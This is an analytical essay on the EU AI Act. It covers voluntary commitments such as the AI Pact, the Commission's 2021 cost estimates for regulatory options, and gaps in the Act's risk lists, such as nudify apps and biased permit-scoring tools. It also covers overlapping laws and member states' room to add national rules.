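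The study shows how much outsiders can verify, which was about half for the average company. A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because most of them did not require it to publish anything and it has good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Companies with high scores might have done the same things without signing. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it.

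Anthropic had the study's second-highest score, at 80%, but is not on the AI Pact's list of signatories. Palantir signed both sets of commitments and scored 37%. The scores concern different promises from those in the Pact, but they suggest that a signature is a poor guide to a company's conduct.

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, tailored to particular kinds of company and open to public verification. Article 95 does fairly well on the first two, since codes under its second paragraph need measurable objectives and a code can cover a single type of product. But it does not require anyone to publish results, so a code that met the legal criteria could be as hard to check as the White House commitments.

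Defenders of voluntary codes argue that they spread good practice cheaply and help companies prepare for later law. They say companies can try different approaches without focusing on legal risk, and can use the same approach in several countries. The AI Pact provides some evidence for this. Lam (2026), in *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary*, describes large organisations helping start-ups and companies reusing their data protection teams, which would have cost less than building new ones. Lam works for Jus Mundi, a legal technology company that signed the Pact and so has an interest in presenting it well, but the Commission's summary of the reports is consistent with this account. In the US study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on safety practices, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Sharing practices may have helped,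 although the members are also among the largest and best-funded AI developers.

Companies seem to adopt good practices most readily when they also profit from them. All 16 companies in the US study reported what their models could do, which is also good marketing, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Participants at the Brussels event cited research from the London School of Economics in which employees saved about five hours a week with AI tools alone and eleven when they also had training. A company needs little persuasion to commit to such training. Voluntary codes are weakest for people who are not a company's customers, such as the sender of a job offer that a spam filter blocks, because the company has less reason to spend money on them.

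The Pact helped to prepare a later law that lightened regulation. The European Commission says that signatories' feedback, including on the cost of compliance, contributed to its proposal for the Digital Omnibus. The final version softened the literacy duty and postponed the high-risk duties, both of which the signatories had pledged to prepare for. The Commission does not say which changes came from their feedback. Companies that have tried to apply a rule are well placed to identify its flaws, but they also have an interest in weakening it, and the people the rule protects do not take part in the Pact's pledges and progress reports.

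## Is it sound to leave most AI systems without binding duties?

Lawmakers deliberately left most AI systems without binding duties. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk acceptance", meaning that the Act tolerates the remaining risk because regulating it would do more harm than good. The argument depends on three claims: that systems outside the Act's lists are mostly harmless, that the burden of binding duties on all of them would outweigh the harm prevented, and that other laws deal with the few that do cause harm.

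The argument for leaving most AI systems without binding duties fails only if serious harms keep arising from uses outside the Act's lists, other laws don't cover those harms, and an affordable duty would have prevented them. A few bad spam filters would not be enough to refute it.

### The options in 2021

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the first draft of the Act, sets out five options and their maximum costs by 2025.

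| Option | Binding requirements | Compliance cost | Verification cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, only a voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion, all voluntary | None |
| 2 | Separate laws for particular uses | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3 | High-risk AI only | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+ | High-risk AI only, with voluntary codes for the rest | As option 3, plus voluntary costs up to a total of €3 billion | Slightly above €100 million |
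| 4 | All AI | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The Commission estimated that the requirements on data, documentation and information would cost a provider at most about €10,000 per system. It cut this to between €6,000 and €7,000 because companies would do some of the work anyway. It said this was 4% to 5% of the €170,000 it assumed an average system costs to develop, though its own figures give 3.5% to 4.1%. It applied its percentage to a forecast €65 billion of AI investment and got a total of about €3 billion if the requirements covered all AI. Its estimate for the binding part of option 3+ was far lower because it expected only 5% to 15% of applications to be high-risk.

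The Commission rated option 4 "much more effective" than existing law at keeping AI safe and protecting fundamental rights, and option 3+ only "more effective". It still rejected option 4 as disproportionate, because most of the extra systems posed little or no risk and the burden could stop companies from building useful ones, such as tools that detect bias or security threats. It also accepted that risks "in reality are not binary", and expected voluntary codes to cover systems just below the high-risk threshold. Since no such code seems to exist yet, the law now works much like plain option 3.

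The Commission's estimate of verification costs for option 4 looks too high because it applied the price of an outside inspection to all AI investment, although the Commission assumed elsewhere that only safety components and remote biometric identification would need one. A bigger problem is that none of the five options would have imposed a light duty on every system. Option 4 would have applied the full high-risk requirements even to a spam filter, so the case against it is weak evidence against a lighter duty.

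### Harmful systems outside the lists

Apps that turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude are the clearest counterexample. Until 2 December 2026, the Act did not ban them by name or list them as high-risk. Article 50 began to require marking of AI-generated images that August, so the apps were no longer strictly minimal-risk, but a mark does little to help the person in the picture. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council describe such material as sexual violence and the risk from these systems as severe.

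Lawmakers closed the gap fairly carefully. Providers may still build image generators that can produce nudity, but they need safeguards, which can include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. The ban does not cover cartoonish images or images made with the explicit consent of the person shown. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make the prohibited material. Private users are not deployers, so criminal law applies to a teenager who targets a classmate.

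The ban took effect 28 months after the Act entered into force. DeepNude, an early app of this kind, appeared in 2019, two years before the Commission's draft, so the lists missed a known harm. This weakens the argument more than missing an unforeseeable harm would.

In Recital 9 of the Omnibus, lawmakers give another example of bias outside the high-risk group. They warn that biased tools for scoring applications for public permits or licences can restrict rights or keep certain groups from public services. Their remedy is the new Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers of such systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards.

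This removes an obstacle, since it is hard to test for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity. A city that suspects its licensing software of bias may now investigate. But the article expressly creates no obligation to test, so a city that never checks breaks no rule in the AI Act.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, are a more debatable case. In 2023 the Parliament wanted to put those of the largest social media platforms on the high-risk list, but the final Act left them out. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argued that harm from manipulative systems can accumulate without any single event crossing a threshold of seriousness. Such harm is easy to miss under a law designed around distinct harms.

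However, lawmakers could rely here on the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The European Parliament and Council made those assessments the starting point for checking AI embedded in such platforms. For the largest platforms, the omission therefore looks more like a decision to divide the work between two laws than an oversight. Smaller platforms have no equivalent duty to assess these risks.

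Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Act's lists cover both too much and too little. Even a tool that finds duplicate files may need an exemption because of the sector it serves. Care robots that talk to elderly people and apps that give advice on exercise and diet are largely unregulated unless they count as medical devices, even though they can affect physical and mental health.

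Ebers concludes that the Act's risk categories are "largely arbitrary" because the evidence behind them is thin. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations, admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and never explained how it had applied its criteria when it chose the areas in Annex III. The Parliament and the Council then added entries with little justification. "Largely arbitrary" goes too far, because the Commission screened a larger pool of uses before settling on its list. But stakeholders had proposed those uses, and screening their proposals doesn't replace evidence on which systems hurt people.

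Defenders can reply that the lists can be amended. Under Article 7 the Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation, but only if the use falls within the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. Permit scoring could probably be added under essential services, but a general recommender system fits none of the areas, and a new ban needs a full legislative procedure. Most minimal-risk systems may well be harmless, as the argument assumes, but the lists are a poor guide to which ones are harmful.

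### The price of duties for all

The argument is stronger on cost, at least against imposing the full high-risk duties. The European Commission put the average annual value added of a firm with fewer than ten employees at €69,000, so complying for one system could take about a tenth of that. Building a simple tool on top of an existing model can cost much less than €170,000 today, so any fixed compliance cost would be a larger share of the total.

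Some critics, including the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, say the Act already overregulates. Ebers objects that it weighs risks but not benefits, whereas EU law on medical devices can accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it. Gasiola and colleagues disagree, and find such balancing in the Act's exceptions. For example, the ban on emotion recognition at work does not apply to medical or safety uses.

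Industry has used this criticism. *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), a press release from the technology trade association CCIA, presents Ebers's study as a warning of unjustified compliance costs. In the June 2024 version of the study, Ebers thanked CCIA for its support and described the research as independent. Technology companies are unlikely to have asked for the complaint about unregulated care robots and health apps, which makes the study more credible.

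On the other side, the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) notes that citizens and civil society were more likely than industry or public authorities to oppose limiting binding requirements to high-risk AI. According to Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, the Commission's own expert group recommended in 2019 that its ethics guidelines be mandatory for AI in the public sector. That rule would have covered permit scoring. The group also asked the Commission to consider duties for private companies, including an assessment of each system's trustworthiness.

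In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi object to the tiers themselves. They argue that the EU weakened its protection of human rights when it moved away from the GDPR's approach, which is built on individual rights. The AI Act does give people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority and a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but the right to an explanation covers only decisions based on high-risk systems.

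The Parliament came closest to a baseline for all AI. Its June 2023 position would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being

The proposal was weaker than it looked because, under the same article, applying the principles would have created no new obligations under the Act. It was still dropped in negotiations with the Council, and the principles moved to recital 27, which is not binding. But the Parliament's separate article on AI literacy became Article 4.

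In the Commission's figures, providing information to users accounts for €3,627 of the €10,780 maximum cost per system, or about a third. Extending only that requirement to all AI would therefore cost roughly €1 billion on its assumptions. A single page stating a system's purpose, its known errors and whom to contact should cost much less.

It is unclear whether a light duty would be worth the money. The Commission rated the options' benefits but did not put a value on the harm that such a duty would prevent. A page about a spam filter might go unread, while one about a permit-scoring tool could help a rejected applicant challenge the decision. That favours starting with systems that public bodies use to make decisions about people, rather than covering all systems at once.

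### What other laws cover

Minimal-risk AI is still subject to general law, some of it demanding.

| Law | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Use of personal data, including fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Systems that process no personal data |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading or aggressive practices, and others that distort consumers' decisions | Employers, public bodies and business customers |
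| General Product Safety Regulation | Dangerous consumer products, which authorities can have recalled | Harms other than to health and safety, such as discrimination |
| New Product Liability Directive | Compensation without proof of fault for injury, damage to property or loss of data caused by defective products, including software | Discrimination and purely financial loss |

The new liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They are only part of what the European Commission intended when it designed the Act. In 2021 it left liability to "distinct future rules", and in 2022 it also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to harm them. It withdrew that proposal in 2025.

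Someone refused a licence by biased software could invoke the GDPR, anti-discrimination law or national administrative law. But the bias would be hard for them to discover, because it shows up only across many decisions and they see only their own. The European Commission justified the Act partly by arguing that AI makes it hard for authorities to check compliance with existing rules and enforce them. The Act addresses this for high-risk systems by requiring documentation and record-keeping. The problem remains for every other system, so it is inconsistent to cite existing rules as a sufficient safeguard.

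Article 79 of the Act appears to fill the gap, since it applies to any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to suspect such a risk must evaluate the system. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it.

However, the evaluation concerns compliance with the Act, which imposes almost no duties on minimal-risk systems. Article 82 allows authorities to act against a dangerous system that complies with the Act, but only if it is high-risk. On a plain reading, an authority could therefore have no ground under either article to order corrective action against a biased permit-scoring tool, even if the tool put fundamental rights at risk.

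Authorities have more options when the danger is physical. The EU's general market surveillance rules, which also apply to AI systems, let them act against products that threaten users' health or safety, even if those products meet every specific requirement. Authorities can also reclassify a system whose provider wrongly exempted it from the high-risk group. Other law therefore protects people reasonably well against injuries and consumer deception, but much less well against discrimination that nobody has a duty to look for.

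### Whether member states can fill the gap

The Act may prevent national parliaments from regulating the AI systems it leaves without binding duties. When an EU law fully harmonises a field, member states can't add stricter rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the 2021 draft fully harmonised the marketing of all AI systems, although it imposed requirements on only a few. A country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI products, for example, would have to use narrow treaty exceptions and obtain the Commission's approval.

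The draft AI Act's effect on national rules about the use of AI was less clear. In a 2016 case brought by Philip Morris, the Court of Justice left countries room for stricter tobacco packaging rules because the EU directive harmonised only "certain aspects" of packaging. The draft Act contained no such wording, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared that it could displace even French rules requiring public bodies to be open about their algorithms. They added that companies could challenge national restrictions as barriers to trade even if the Act harmonised the field only in part.

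This was partly the intention. The European Commission wrote that systems outside the high-risk group would be "in principle shielded" from unilateral national regulation. But elsewhere in the same document it predicted that countries were "likely to refrain" from regulating low-risk products, which suggests that the law would not forbid them to.

The enacted text keeps the main problem. Article 1 still provides harmonised rules for the marketing and use of AI systems in general, and recital 1 still rules out national restrictions "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". Ebers notes that the EU has no general power to harmonise human rights law, so lawmakers based the Act on the EU's power to remove barriers to trade. That legal basis gives a court some reason to favour free movement in doubtful cases.

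But lawmakers made several changes that help member states. They narrowed the definition of AI, which leaves countries free to regulate simpler software. Article 2(11) allows national laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. Article 50 preserves other national transparency duties for deployers, which should help the French rules, although a court could limit that clause to the chatbots and synthetic content the article covers. These exceptions could also be used against member states, because a company could argue that lawmakers would have written more of them if they had wanted countries to have more freedom.

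Italy has tested these limits cautiously. Its AI law of September 2025 requires lawyers and other professionals to tell clients about the AI systems they use, whatever the risk tier, but states that it creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU Act. A country would probably face little legal risk if it required its own licensing offices to test their software for bias, since it would be regulating its own administration. A national accuracy standard for every spam filter on sale would be much easier to challenge.
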